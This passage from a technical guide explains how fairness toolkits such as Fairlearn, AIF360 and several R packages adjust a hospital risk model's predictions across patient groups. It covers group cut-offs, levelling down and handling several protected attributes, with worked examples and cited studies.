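$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(s,s')] + E[k(t,t')] - 2E[k(s,t)].$$

If the two sets have the same distribution of scores, patients' scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the penalty is zero. The false positive rates then match at every cut-off, which helps a hospital that changes its cut-off when it is short of nurses.

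MinDiff works poorly when one set is small, because the penalty then depends on which few of its patients are in each training batch. A large penalty weight can also push all the scores towards the same value. If the hospital applies MinDiff to both sick and well patients in groups with different illness rates, it will face the conflict between equal error rates and calibration.

#### Two specialised options in AIF360

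AIF360's meta fair classifier lets the user choose the selection rate or the false discovery rate as its fairness metric. The false discovery rate option is useful because exponentiated gradient can't control the share of positive predictions that are wrong. GerryFair trains a model to be fair to many subgroups at once, using the kind of subgroup audit that Kearns and colleagues proposed.

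## How do the methods that adjust finished predictions work?

Post-processing methods change only how the hospital turns a model's predictions into flags, so they work on a vendor's model without access to its training data or code. To set up the adjustment, an analyst needs the model's scores for past patients, each patient's group and whether each patient fell ill. To apply it to a new patient, the hospital needs only that patient's score and group.

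Every method in the table uses the new patient's group, so the hospital has to decide what to do when the group is missing from the record. Fairlearn's example treats "Unknown" as another race.

| Method | Toolkit | Works from | Metric it targets | Random decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThresholdOptimizer | Fairlearn | Scores | Equal selection rates, TPRs or FPRs, or equalized odds | Usually |
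| Equalized odds post-processing | AIF360 | Yes-or-no flags | Equalized odds | Yes |
| Calibrated equalized odds | AIF360 | Calibrated scores | Equal average error of a chosen kind | Yes |
| Reject option classification | AIF360 | Scores | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or average odds difference | No |

AIF360 also has deterministic reranking, which reorders a ranked list so that each group gets a set share of the top places. Aequitas has two simple threshold methods. One gives every group the same rate, such as a false positive rate of 10%, and the other also keeps a rate for the whole population at a chosen level.

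### A separate cut-off for each group

The comparison of metrics used two groups, each with 100 sick and 400 well patients. The model catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the well in group A, against 70% and 30% in group B. Suppose it flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the hospital lowers the cut-off for group B to 15%. If that flags 58 more patients, 10 of them sick, group B's TPR rises to 80%, which matches group A's and satisfies equal opportunity. The other 48 are false alarms, which raise group B's FPR to 42%.

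Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer automates this search. It tries the possible cut-offs in each group and picks the combination that equalises the chosen rate and does best on a second goal, such as accuracy. By default it trains the model first, but Fairlearn's developers explain that setting `prefit=True` skips this step. The vendor's model needs the same interface as a scikit-learn model, so the analyst may need to write a short wrapper that returns its scores.

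Two groups seldom have exactly the same true positive rate at any pair of cut-offs, because real data contain a limited number of scores. Fairlearn therefore chooses at random between two cut-offs. In its example on hospital readmissions among people with diabetes, it flags every woman with a score above 0.110 and a random 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, it relies almost entirely on a single cut-off of 0.104. Since version 0.13, users can instead allow the groups to differ by a set amount, though not for equalized odds.

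The match is exact only for the patients used to set the cut-offs. With 100 sick patients in a group, a measured TPR of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so some of the gap will probably reappear in new patients.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and proved that adjusting the output afterwards can be optimal. If the score is the best possible estimate of risk from a patient's records and group, the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds or equal opportunity needs only that score and the group. If the score is imperfect and no error has a loss greater than 1, the extra expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2}$ times a measure of how far the score's distribution is from that of the ideal score. This bound may guarantee little if the vendor trained the model mostly on group A, because the scores for group B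 may then be far from ideal, and no cut-off can restore information that the scores lack.

The method also can't detect why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In one, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses a factor such as income that directly predicts the outcome and differs between the groups. Post-processing makes the same correction in both, although many people would consider only the first score unfair. To tell the two apart, someone at the hospital has to look at the model's inputs, which a vendor may not want to reveal.

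### Equalized odds from yes-or-no flags

Some vendors supply a flag but no score. The hospital can still achieve equalized odds by changing some flags at random, as AIF360's equalized odds method does.

Let $k$ be the share of group A's flagged patients who keep their flag, and $f$ the share of its unflagged patients who gain one. To match group B's TPR of 70% and FPR of 30%, they must satisfy

$$0.8k + 0.2f = 0.7, \qquad 0.2k + 0.8f = 0.3.$$

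The solution is $k = 0.833$ and $f = 0.167$. The hospital withdraws the flag from a random 16.7% of group A's flagged patients and flags a random 16.7% of its unflagged patients. Of the 80 sick patients the model flagged in group A, about 13 lose their flag, and about 3 of the 20 it missed gain one. The hospital finds 10 fewer sick patients in group A and raises 40 more false alarms there. The flags in group B stay the same.

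The adjustment also doesn't save the nurses any work. The original model flags 350 patients, of whom 150 are sick, while the adjusted model flags 380, of whom 140 are sick.

This is still the best answer if the goal is balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of well patients left unflagged. Random changes can lower a group's performance but can't raise it above what the original flags allow, so group A has to move to group B's level. The code in IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) optimises for balanced accuracy by minimising the FPR minus the TPR, summed over the two groups, without accounting for how common the illness is.

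Plain accuracy would lead to something worse. With 20% of patients sick, the adjusted flags are wrong for

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.30$$

of patients. A model that flags nobody is wrong for only 0.20 of them, and it satisfies equalized odds perfectly because both rates are zero in both groups. Plain accuracy is the default goal in ThresholdOptimizer, according to Fairlearn's parameter list, so a hospital predicting a rare illness should change it.

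The right goal depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. In this example, balanced accuracy gives one missed patient the same weight as four false alarms. The 70% and 30% solution is best if a missed patient is as bad as about 1.7 to 9.3 false alarms. Below that range, it is better to flag nobody, and above it, the hospital should flag everyone.

AIF360's version also has a practical flaw. It changes the predictions for a fixed share of the patients submitted together, rounding the number down, instead of drawing a random number for each patient. In this example, 16.7% of five flagged patients rounds down to none. A hospital that submits patients one at a time would get the vendor's original flags back, with the original gap.

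### Equalized odds from full scores

The hospital has more options with scores than with flags. A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its TPR against its FPR at every cut-off. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. If one group's curve lies wholly above the other's, the only ordinary cut-offs that achieve this flag nobody or everybody.

Fairlearn gets round this by ignoring the score for some patients in the better-served group and flagging a fixed share of them at random. This pulls the group's results down to the lower curve. When Fairlearn's developers applied it to the readmission data, with race as the sensitive feature, the rules included these:

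| Group | Decisions that ignore the score | Chance of a flag with a very low score |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 45% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 31% | 16% |
| African American | 11% | 5% |
| Caucasian | 7% | 4% |
| Other | 0% | 0% |

The model ranked patients most accurately within the Asian group, so the method randomized that group's decisions the most. An Asian patient with the highest score in the data would still have a 22% chance of not being flagged. Asian patients are a small group in these data, so part of the apparent accuracy advantage may be noise. To that extent, the method would be making their predictions worse to correct a gap that doesn't exist.

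### Calibrated equalized odds

AIF360's calibrated version is designed to narrow the gap in errors between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. It finds the group with the smaller average error and replaces a random share of that group's scores with the group's overall illness rate.

Suppose the average predicted risk among sick patients is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The average error for sick patients is then 0.5 and 0.6. If everyone in group A had a score of 20%, its illness rate, the error there would be 0.8. The share of scores to replace is therefore

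$$\frac{0.6 - 0.5}{0.8 - 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A random third of group A's patients get a score of 20%, whatever their records contain. Those scores are still calibrated, because about 20% of these patients fall ill. AIF360's default cut-off of 50% flags none of them, and a cut-off of 20% or lower flags them all.

No score in group B changes, so any equality comes entirely from worse predictions for group A. The method equalises average scores, so the TPR at the hospital's cut-off can still differ between groups. If the groups have different illness rates, the method can't equalise errors for both sick and well patients, for the reason given in the proof about calibration.

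The user can match errors among the sick, errors among the well, or a weighted mix of the two, which is the default. The code in AIF360 (2018) weights both kinds of error in the mix by the share of patients who are well. That looks like a mistake, since only false alarms concern well patients, so choosing one kind of error is safer.

### Reject option classification

This method changes decisions only near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. It gives the favourable label to every patient in that range who belongs to the unprivileged group, and the unfavourable label to every patient there who belongs to the privileged group.

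With a cut-off of 20% and a margin of 5 points, the hospital would flag everyone in group B with a risk between 15% and 25%, and nobody in group A in that range. This is the same as using a cut-off of 15% for group B and 25% for group A, so the method is another way of setting group-specific cut-offs, without randomness. The two cut-offs are easy to explain, though a patient in group A with a 24% risk may object that a patient in group B with a 16% risk got the nurse's visit.

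AIF360's code tests 100 cut-offs, with 50 margins for each. It keeps the combinations that bring the fairness metric within 0.05 of zero and selects the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The result could be 20% for group A and 15% for group B, which leaves group A no worse off, but the search gives no preference to that solution.

A few details can catch out the analyst:

- The average odds difference is one of the three metrics on offer, and it can be zero when both error rates are worse in group B.
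- If no combination meets the limits, the code in an older release gives a warning and picks the lowest value of the metric. Because the metric has a sign, that can be the combination that treats the unprivileged group worst.
- The scikit-learn-style version in AIF360 doesn't search at all. It uses a cut-off of 50% and a margin of 10 points unless the user changes them, so a hospital whose scores rarely exceed 30% would flag almost nobody.

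Bellamy and colleagues called reject option classification a decent choice on average for a model the user can't alter, but "brittle".

### The case against levelling down

The ten patients lost in group A are an example of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is common in fairness methods and usually unjustified.

Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same true positive rate but doesn't specify what it should be, so rates of 0%, 70% or 100% in both groups all satisfy it. Developers usually choose the rate that gives the highest accuracy. Changing predictions for borderline patients reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such patients. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to flag some of them in the worse-served group and remove flags from some in the better-served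 one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is optimal for a calibrated score.

Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360 on standard income and credit data. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. They acknowledge that these results don't prove the loss was avoidable. They also complain that the usual reports give only the gap between groups, which hides who lost and who gained.

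Their main objection is that, in cases like cancer screening, levelling down makes the numbers equal by missing more cancers in white patients, without finding any additional cancers in anyone. Flagging more Black patients whose cancers a model tends to miss can save lives, even if it also causes more false alarms. They add that levelling down can damage solidarity between groups, and they compare it with the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them, which the US Supreme Court upheld.

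They do accept some exceptions. Taking an entrenched advantage away from one group may be necessary when the resource is scarce, as with funding for college sports. A developer might also lower a model's performance temporarily to stop a company from deploying it before it works for everyone. But someone has to justify doing so, and they found that developers of fairness methods rarely try to.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in the same limit. Under equalized odds, a model can perform only as well as it does for the worst-served group, so whoever uses it has a reason to collect better data on that group. This argument is stronger for lending, their main example, because a bank loses profit when its predictions are poor. In the hospital, poor predictions harm the sick patients in group A instead.

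### Levelling up

With full scores, a method can equalise the groups' error rates without levelling down. In the running example, both groups could have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 42%. Group B would gain 10 correct flags and group A would lose none, but group A would have 88 more false alarms for no medical reason. A program that maximises balanced accuracy would still reject this solution, because its balanced accuracy is 69%, compared with 70% for the levelled-down one.

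Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach. Making results worse for group A then has no benefit.

| | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Sick patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 150 | 200 |
| Equalized odds from the flags | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 140 | 240 |
| Equalized odds from the scores, at an 80% TPR | 80%, 42% | 80%, 42% | 160 | 336 |
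| Minimum TPR of 80% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 42% | 160 | 248 |

The minimum rate does not satisfy equalized odds, but it is the best of the three adjustments here. It finds as many sick patients as either of the others, and no group does worse than it would under equalized odds at the same true positive rate.

When Mittelstadt and colleagues applied increasing minimum selection rates to the income data, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Accuracy was typically lower than with ordinary fairness constraints at the same level of equality. They reported results on the training data because the test data were noisier, so the experiment is better evidence of how the method behaves than of how well it would work on new people.

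ThresholdOptimizer can only match rates across groups, not set a minimum rate. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that can set one, but a hospital can also do this by hand. For each group, the analyst keeps the current cut-off if it catches at least 80% of the sick, and otherwise lowers it to the highest cut-off that does.

Nurses still have to visit the 58 extra patients flagged in group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want organisations to add capacity when they level up, for example by screening more often for cancer in groups whose cancers a model tends to miss. If the hospital can't pay for the extra visits, it has to take some from other patients, possibly in group A. That would be a real trade-off, because group B would gain visits that group A lost.

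Of the flagged patients in group B, 32% would be sick, down from 37%, which matters if flagged patients get a biopsy. Better data on group B could avoid the extra false alarms, but that would require training a new model.

### When chance decides

As with exponentiated gradient, the same patient can get different decisions on different runs. The equalized odds adjustment to the flags gives each flagged patient in group A a one in six chance of losing the flag on each run.

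Repeated runs can also make the two groups' rates unequal again. Suppose the hospital runs the model each morning with a fresh random draw and sends a nurse to anyone it has flagged in the past three days. If the records stay the same, an unflagged patient in group A has a 42% chance of being flagged at least once in those three days. Group A's TPR rises to about 88% and its FPR to about 54%, while group B's stay at 70% and 30%.

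The analyst can see the probabilities behind Fairlearn's random decisions by printing each group's rule from `interpolation_dict`, which is where the readmission figures above come from. For individual patients, the function `_pmf_predict` returns the probability of each label. It appears in the test code that Snyk's *How to use the fairlearn.postprocessing.ThresholdOptimizer function in fairlearn* reproduces. By Python convention, the leading underscore means that the function is for internal use and may change without notice.

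Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable. But if the hospital scores patients one at a time, each patient gets the same random number, so two patients with the same probability always get the same decision. Storing a separate draw for each patient avoids this problem.

The hospital can often avoid randomness. In the readmission example, it could use 0.110 or 0.096 as the only cut-off for women and accept a small gap in TPR. Avoiding randomness is harder with equalized odds, which relies much more on random decisions. *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* describes error_parity, a separate package that lets users set a tolerance for equalized odds and weight the two kinds of error differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) proposes a form of threshold optimisation intended to preserve individual as well as group fairness.

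Fairlearn's developers warn that giving people a positive label with a fixed probability, regardless of their records, is unacceptable in some settings, and that using separate cut-offs for different groups might count as illegal discrimination. Randomly withholding a nurse's visit from a patient whom the model has correctly flagged is much harder to defend than randomly giving one to a well patient, which does little harm.

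## Can the mitigation methods protect several attributes at once?

Fairlearn's methods and AIF360's newer, scikit-learn-style methods accept several protected attributes, but most of AIF360's original methods work with only one attribute or two groups. This limit matters because a method that narrows the gap between groups for one attribute can widen it for another.

### Two possible aims

A hospital that wants to protect patients by race, sex and age can aim for parity on each attribute separately or on every combination of the three. Under the second aim, older Black women, for example, would get the same rates as younger White men. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) calls these aims "independent" and "intersectional" group fairness. With five race groups, two sexes and four age bands, separate parity covers 5 + 2 + 4 = 11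 groups, while combined parity covers 5 × 2 × 4 = 40.

Combined parity guarantees separate parity, because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. If the model flags 20% of every combination, it also flags 20% of each race, each sex and each age band. Lee, Antonio and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) that the guarantee extends to any subset of the attributes, so it also covers the 38 combinations that involve only two of them.

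A method that aims for parity on each protected attribute separately can completely miss disparities between subgroups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose the hospital's training data contain 100 patients in each of four subgroups, and the hospital applies reweighing, which makes some records count more than others.

| | Ill | Well | Weights by race or by sex | Weights by combination (ill, well) |
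|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 90 | All 1 | 2.00, 0.89 |
| Black men | 30 | 70 | All 1 | 0.67, 1.14 |
| White women | 30 | 70 | All 1 | 0.67, 1.14 |
| White men | 10 | 90 | All 1 | 2.00, 0.89 |

The recorded illness rate is 20% for each race and for each sex, so reweighing by either attribute alone changes nothing. Reweighing by race and sex combined brings the weighted rate to 20% in all four subgroups.

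Combined parity is the stronger goal, but it needs far more data. If the hospital has 1,000 sick patients, each of the 40 combinations contains 25 on average. A TPR of 70% measured on 25 patients has a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 6 points for an age band of 250. If a method equalises all 40 measured rates, much of the variation it removes will therefore be sampling noise.

### What each method accepts

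| Method | What it accepts | What it tries to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360: adversarial debiasing, original | One attribute | Groups on that attribute |
| AIF360: adversarial debiasing, scikit-learn style | Several attributes | Every combination |
| AIF360: reweighing, original | Two pools of patients | The two pools |
| AIF360: reweighing, scikit-learn style | Several attributes | Every combination |
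| AIF360: disparate impact remover, meta fair classifier, prejudice remover | One attribute | Groups on that attribute |
| AIF360: equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification | Two pools of patients | The two pools |
| AIF360: GerryFair | Several attributes | Many subgroups, with more weight on large ones |
| Fairlearn: exponentiated gradient, grid search, ThresholdOptimizer | Several attributes | Every combination |
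| Fairlearn: CorrelationRemover | Several attributes | Each attribute separately |
| Aequitas Flow's methods | One group column | The groups in that column |

The original adversarial debiasing has the strictest limit. In release 0.2.3 of AIF360, the code stops with an error if the analyst lists more than one privileged or unprivileged group. If the analyst instead defines one unprivileged group by two attributes, such as Black women, the code runs without an error but reads only the first attribute name. It would then train the model against race and ignore sex, which is more dangerous because the analyst gets no warning. The current AIF360 documentation describes the same two group arguments, so the limit probably still applies.

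The scikit-learn-style version in AIF360 takes a list of attributes and treats every combination of their values as a group. If the analyst doesn't name any attributes, it uses all the protected attributes in the dataset, which could produce 40 groups.

AIF360's original reweighing accepts a list of groups but combines them into two pools, privileged and unprivileged. If an analyst lists White men as privileged and the other three subgroups as unprivileged, the code calculates four weights, one for each pairing of pool and outcome. Sick Black women and sick White women then get the same weight even if their illness rates are very different. AIF360's scikit-learn-style version calculates a separate weight for each group and outcome, so 40 groups get 80 weights. The post-processing methods use two pools, like the original reweighing, as the copy of AIF360's calibrated equalized odds code on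 Snyk shows.

In AIF360, the disparate impact remover, meta fair classifier and prejudice remover each accept only one protected attribute. The scikit-learn-style part of AIF360 has no version of these three methods. An analyst could merge several attributes into one column, with values such as "Black female", but code written for two groups may not handle 40 groups. Lale, a separate Python library, has a wrapper that lets the disparate impact remover take several attributes. The wrapper combines the reference groups into one, such as White men, and again pools everyone else.

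Fairlearn's maintainers say that all of its mitigation methods support several sensitive features and features with more than two values. Exponentiated gradient, grid search and ThresholdOptimizer first merge the columns into one label per combination. In ThresholdOptimizer, this is visible in `interpolation_dict`, which lists one rule for each merged label. Passing race, sex and age band therefore means aiming for parity across every combination of the three. For equal opportunity, exponentiated gradient would have to meet 80 inequalities, compared with 22 for parity on each attribute separately. AIF360's grid search and exponentiated gradient both use Fairlearn's code.

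CorrelationRemover instead fits a linear regression that adds up the separate effects of the sensitive columns. Suppose Black men and White women average six earlier hospital visits, while Black women and White men average two. If the subgroups are equally large, the average is four for each race and each sex. The regression therefore removes nothing, and the gap between subgroups stays in the data.

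The standard examples in Aequitas Flow pass one sensitive column to the mitigation methods. An analyst who wants parity across combinations of attributes has to join their columns into one first, as with Aequitas' audits.

### GerryFair

GerryFair is AIF360's method for large numbers of subgroups. Like the audit by Kearns and colleagues, it defines each subgroup by a cut-off on a weighted sum of the protected attributes. For example, if each patient gets one point for being Black and one for being a woman, the patients with more than 1.5 points are Black women. The analyst doesn't have to list the subgroups in advance.

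Training is a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner fits a model that balances accuracy against the current penalties for unfairness. The auditor then searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the method adds a penalty for it. In each round, both respond to the average of the other's earlier moves, a procedure called fictitious play. Training ends when the auditor finds no violation above a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of rounds, 10 by default.

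GerryFair's default tolerance is 0.01, and it applies to gaps weighted by subgroup size. GerryFair would stop without correcting the 30-point gap in the earlier example, because that gap affected 2% of patients and its weighted value was only 0.006. Lowering the tolerance to 0.005 would catch that gap, but the method would also try to correct 1-point gaps in groups that make up half the patients.

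The hospital would also need to change the default metric from the false positive rate to the false negative rate. AIF360's version can also equalise selection rates, which the original GerryFair package cannot. However, it supports only linear regression, support vector machines, decision trees and kernel regression, so a hospital that uses boosted trees would have to replace its model.

### What happens to the attribute left out

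Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested how much a method applied to one protected attribute harms fairness on others. They used five datasets: one each on income, reoffending and loan default, and two versions of a US health survey. Each dataset had two protected attributes with two values each. They applied each of 11 methods to one attribute and measured fairness on the other, using four kinds of model and three fairness metrics. That gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

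A second experiment applied the methods to both attributes together and measured the widest gap among the four subgroups. The table shows the share of scenarios with each result.

| Method | One attribute: the other got worse | Of all scenarios, much worse | Both attributes: widest gap shrank | Of all scenarios, shrank a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 49% | 3% | 90% | 68% |
| Disparate impact remover | 54% | 2% | 68% | 43% |
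| Meta fair classifier | 82% | 69% | 28% | 17% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64% | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| Prejudice remover | 71% | 45% | 75% | 53% |
| Equalized odds | 23% | 3% | 85% | 52% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 38% | 4% | 62% | 43% |
| Reject option classification | 85% | 68% | 7% | 0% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88% | 63% | 57% | 38% |
| MAAT | 29% | 4% | 98% | 72% |
| FairMask | 50% | 18% | 93% | 68% |

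The last three methods come from software engineering research and are not in the four toolkits. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records to balance the data. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute. FairMask replaces people's protected attributes with values predicted from their other data.

Mitigating bias for one attribute reduced fairness for the other in an average of 57.5% of scenarios. This figure overstates the harm, because a method with no real effect on the second attribute would appear to make fairness slightly worse about half the time by chance. Reweighing's 49% is therefore not alarming, especially as the change was large in only 3% of scenarios. Large changes, which occurred in an average of 29.1% of scenarios, are better evidence of harm, and most of them come from five methods.

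Chen and colleagues counted a change as "large" if it was statistically significant and had an effect size (Cliff's delta) of at least 0.428. For a drop in fairness, this means that a random run with mitigation would be less fair than a random run without it at least 71% of the time. A small change can therefore count as large if it is consistent across runs.

Reject option classification, for example, can widen the gap by race when an analyst applies it to sex, with women as the unprivileged group. White women and non-White men may often have scores near the cut-off, because each group is privileged on one attribute and unprivileged on the other. The method then gives the favourable label to more of the White women and fewer of the non-White men.

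Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is less common when the two attributes are positively correlated, so that people privileged on one are more often privileged on the other. Across the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the strength of that link had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of scenarios where harm occurred. This is weak evidence, since the attributes were nearly unrelated in every dataset. The two health survey datasets had almost identical correlations between race and sex, yet harm occurred in 74% and 64% of scenarios for the two attributes in one dataset, and 49% and 52% in the other. A hospital can't use the correlation to predict whether a method is safe, so it should measure fairness on the other attributes before and after mitigation.

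### What it costs to handle both

Handling two attributes instead of one barely changed the average loss of accuracy, from 2.1% to 2.4%. The average loss in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers who report only accuracy can miss a real loss in performance.

The loss varied widely between methods, however. The prejudice remover's F1 loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%, which accounts for most of the increase in the average. Without this method, the average F1 loss would have risen from about 0.005 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighing for both attributes left F1 almost unchanged, and the equalized odds method lost slightly less F1 with two attributes than with one.

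The benefits were moderate. The widest gap in TPR among the four subgroups shrank by an average of 23% with reweighing, 29% with MAAT and 32% with FairMask. With reject option classification, the gap grew by 40%.

Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces more and more of a model's predictions with the most common label. This narrows the gaps between groups because more people get the same prediction, but it makes the model less useful. On average, the methods offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than the baseline in only 52% of cases, and in 18% they made both worse. MAAT and FairMask did best, each beating the baseline in 81% of cases, followed by reweighing at 77%.

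For a hospital that can retrain its model, the scikit-learn-style version of reweighing is a sensible first choice among the toolkit methods because it is simple and did well with two attributes. For a vendor's model, the equalized odds method had the best record, though it has the levelling-down problem described earlier. Both recommendations are tentative because the experiment covered only four subgroups, and the three best methods had worse trade-offs when one outcome was much rarer, as is common in medicine. One of the three fairness metrics, the average odds difference, can also miss gaps that cancel each other out.

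### Newer methods for several attributes

Researchers have since proposed methods designed for several attributes from the start. None of those below is part of the four toolkits.

Lee and colleagues aim for demographic parity by adding a penalty based on distance covariance, which measures whether people with very different protected attributes also tend to get very different predictions. Because the penalty uses distances, it can handle age in years alongside categories such as race and sex, so the hospital wouldn't need to choose age bands. On the COMPAS data, enforcing parity only between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants left gaps by gender and among the other ethnic groups. Applying the penalty to all the attributes together brought the average predictions of all subgroups close together. The method could be slow on large hospital datasets because the number of calculations grows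 with the square of the number of patients.

In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) extend the prejudice remover's penalty to combinations of attributes and to other fairness metrics, including equal opportunity. They tested it on the Adult income data with eight subgroups defined by race, sex and relationship status. With a strong enough penalty, the selection rates of all eight came within 20 percentage points of one another, and so did the true positive rates when the method targeted those instead. This is a loose standard, since a diagnostic model that detects 80% of sick patients in one subgroup and 60% in another would meet it.

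The equal opportunity results were weaker because only people with high incomes count towards the TPR, and the non-White subgroups had few of them. A hospital predicting a rare illness would have the same difficulty. The choice of metric also mattered, since some gaps in TPR grew when Monnier and colleagues used the penalty to equalise accuracy.

They also compared MIFair with an earlier method by Cho and colleagues on 20 subgroups of the Adult data. The table shows selected settings. The total gap is the sum of the distances between each subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate.

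| | Accuracy | Total gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.6% | 1.10 |
| MIFair, moderate penalty | 83.4% | 0.61 |
| MIFair, strong penalty | 78.8% | 0.19 |
| Cho and colleagues' method, moderate penalty | 76.0% | 0.02 |

About 76% of people in this dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate and have no gap. Cho and colleagues' method did no better than such a model at this setting, and MIFair with a strong penalty was only about 3 points more accurate.

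*MMM-fair* (Swati and Panagiotou, 2025) describes a toolkit that builds boosted trees while penalising unfairness on several attributes. It trains many models in one run and plots the trade-offs between accuracy and different kinds of fairness, so that a team can choose a model. It also has a chat interface for people who don't write code. The penalty combines a separate fairness term for each attribute, so it appears to aim for parity on each attribute separately, although the toolkit can also display subgroups. The developers say that it reduces disparities without sacrificing accuracy, but they give no figures, and they recommend it only for small and medium-sized analyses.

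Yang and colleagues worked out what the most accurate model would look like under a chosen limit on unfairness. Without such a limit, the best rule flags everyone whose risk $\eta(x)$ exceeds a cut-off $c$. With an equal opportunity requirement for every combination, the rule becomes

$$\text{flag if } \eta(x) > c + \sum_m k_m\,P(Y=1, S=m \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $S$ is the patient's combination of attributes, and $k_m$ is a constant for combination $m$, which is negative for a subgroup that needs more flags. If the hospital knows the patient's combination and may use it, the rule reduces to a fixed cut-off of $c/(1-k_m)$ for each combination. With $c = 20\%$ and $k_m = -0.25$, for example, the cut-off is 16%. If the hospital can't use the combination directly, the rule uses the probability that the patient belongs to each subgroup.

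The same mathematics applies to separate parity, which in the hospital's case needs 11 constants instead of 40. In tests on the Adult and COMPAS data with four subgroups, methods based on the rule usually gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than exponentiated gradient. But the rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct. All the fairness methods lost more performance on COMPAS than on Adult when they couldn't use group membership, probably because COMPAS has too few records to estimate those probabilities well.

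## What do the R packages add?

R is common in biostatistics, so the people who check a hospital's model may prefer to work in it. With the packages below, they can measure the usual gaps between groups, put confidence intervals around them, reweight training data, adjust cut-offs and fit regression models with a limit on unfairness, all without Python. None of them offers exponentiated gradient or an equivalent of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer.

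| Package | Metrics | Mitigation methods | Protected attributes | Latest release on CRAN, R's main package archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairmetrics | Ten in its standard report, with confidence intervals | None | One column with two groups | 1.0.7 (October 2025) |
| fairmodels | 12 | Reweighting, resampling, disparate impact remover, reject option pivot, group cut-offs | One column, any number of groups | 1.2.2 (November 2025) |
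| fairness | Common group metrics | None | One column, any number of groups | 1.2.3 (December 2025) |
| mlr3fairness | 18 | Reweighing, equalized odds, fairml's models | Several columns, except for equalized odds | 0.4.0 (June 2025) |
| fairml | None | Fair regression models | Several columns when used through mlr3fairness | 0.9.1 (March 2026) |
| fairadapt | None | Adapts data through a causal graph | One attribute | 1.0.0 (September 2024) |
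| aif360 | AIF360's, through Python | Five of AIF360's, through Python | One column name and one value per group | 0.1.0 (June 2020), since removed |

### A clinical example with confidence intervals

For a clinical audit, fairmetrics is probably the best place to start, because it gives a bootstrap confidence interval for every gap. In *Fairmetrics*, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) demonstrated the package on 1,776 patients with respiratory failure from MIMIC-II, a database of intensive care records. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 700 patients to predict who would die within 28 days of admission. They tested it on the other 1,076, using a predicted risk of 41% as the cut-off for predicting death.

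| | Women | Men | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17% | 8% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| FNR | 38% | 62% | −24 points (−39 to −9) |
| FPR | 8% | 3% | 5 points (2 to 8) |
| PPV | 62% | 66% | −4 points (−21 to 13) |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | −1 point (−5 to 3) |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

The model missed 62% of the men who died and 38% of the women who died. The interval for that gap is wide but far from zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy, PPV and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) show no clear difference between the sexes, so an analyst who checked only those three would have judged the model acceptable.

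In the same output, the average predicted risk among patients who died was 46% for women and 37% for men. The cut-off of 41% falls between the two, which helps explain the gap. The published rates imply that roughly 17% of the women and 14% of the men died, so the men's actual risk wasn't much lower. A lower cut-off for men would catch more of the deaths but also produce more false alarms.

Smith and colleagues' claim that existing software gives only point estimates may be true of the older R packages, but not of Fairlearn and Fairness Indicators, which can also bootstrap. A more distinctive advantage of fairmetrics is that it needs only R, while the fairness package has 141 dependencies by their count. That matters on a hospital computer where every installation needs approval.

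The package's main limit is that it compares only two groups, as Gao, Smith and Chou (2025) state in its CRAN title. Smith and colleagues explain that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate fairness across more than two groups, and cite Lum and colleagues' work on biased summary measures. An analyst with five race categories could compare them two at a time, but that takes ten runs, and some of the ten intervals may exclude zero by chance.

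### A quick verdict from fairmodels

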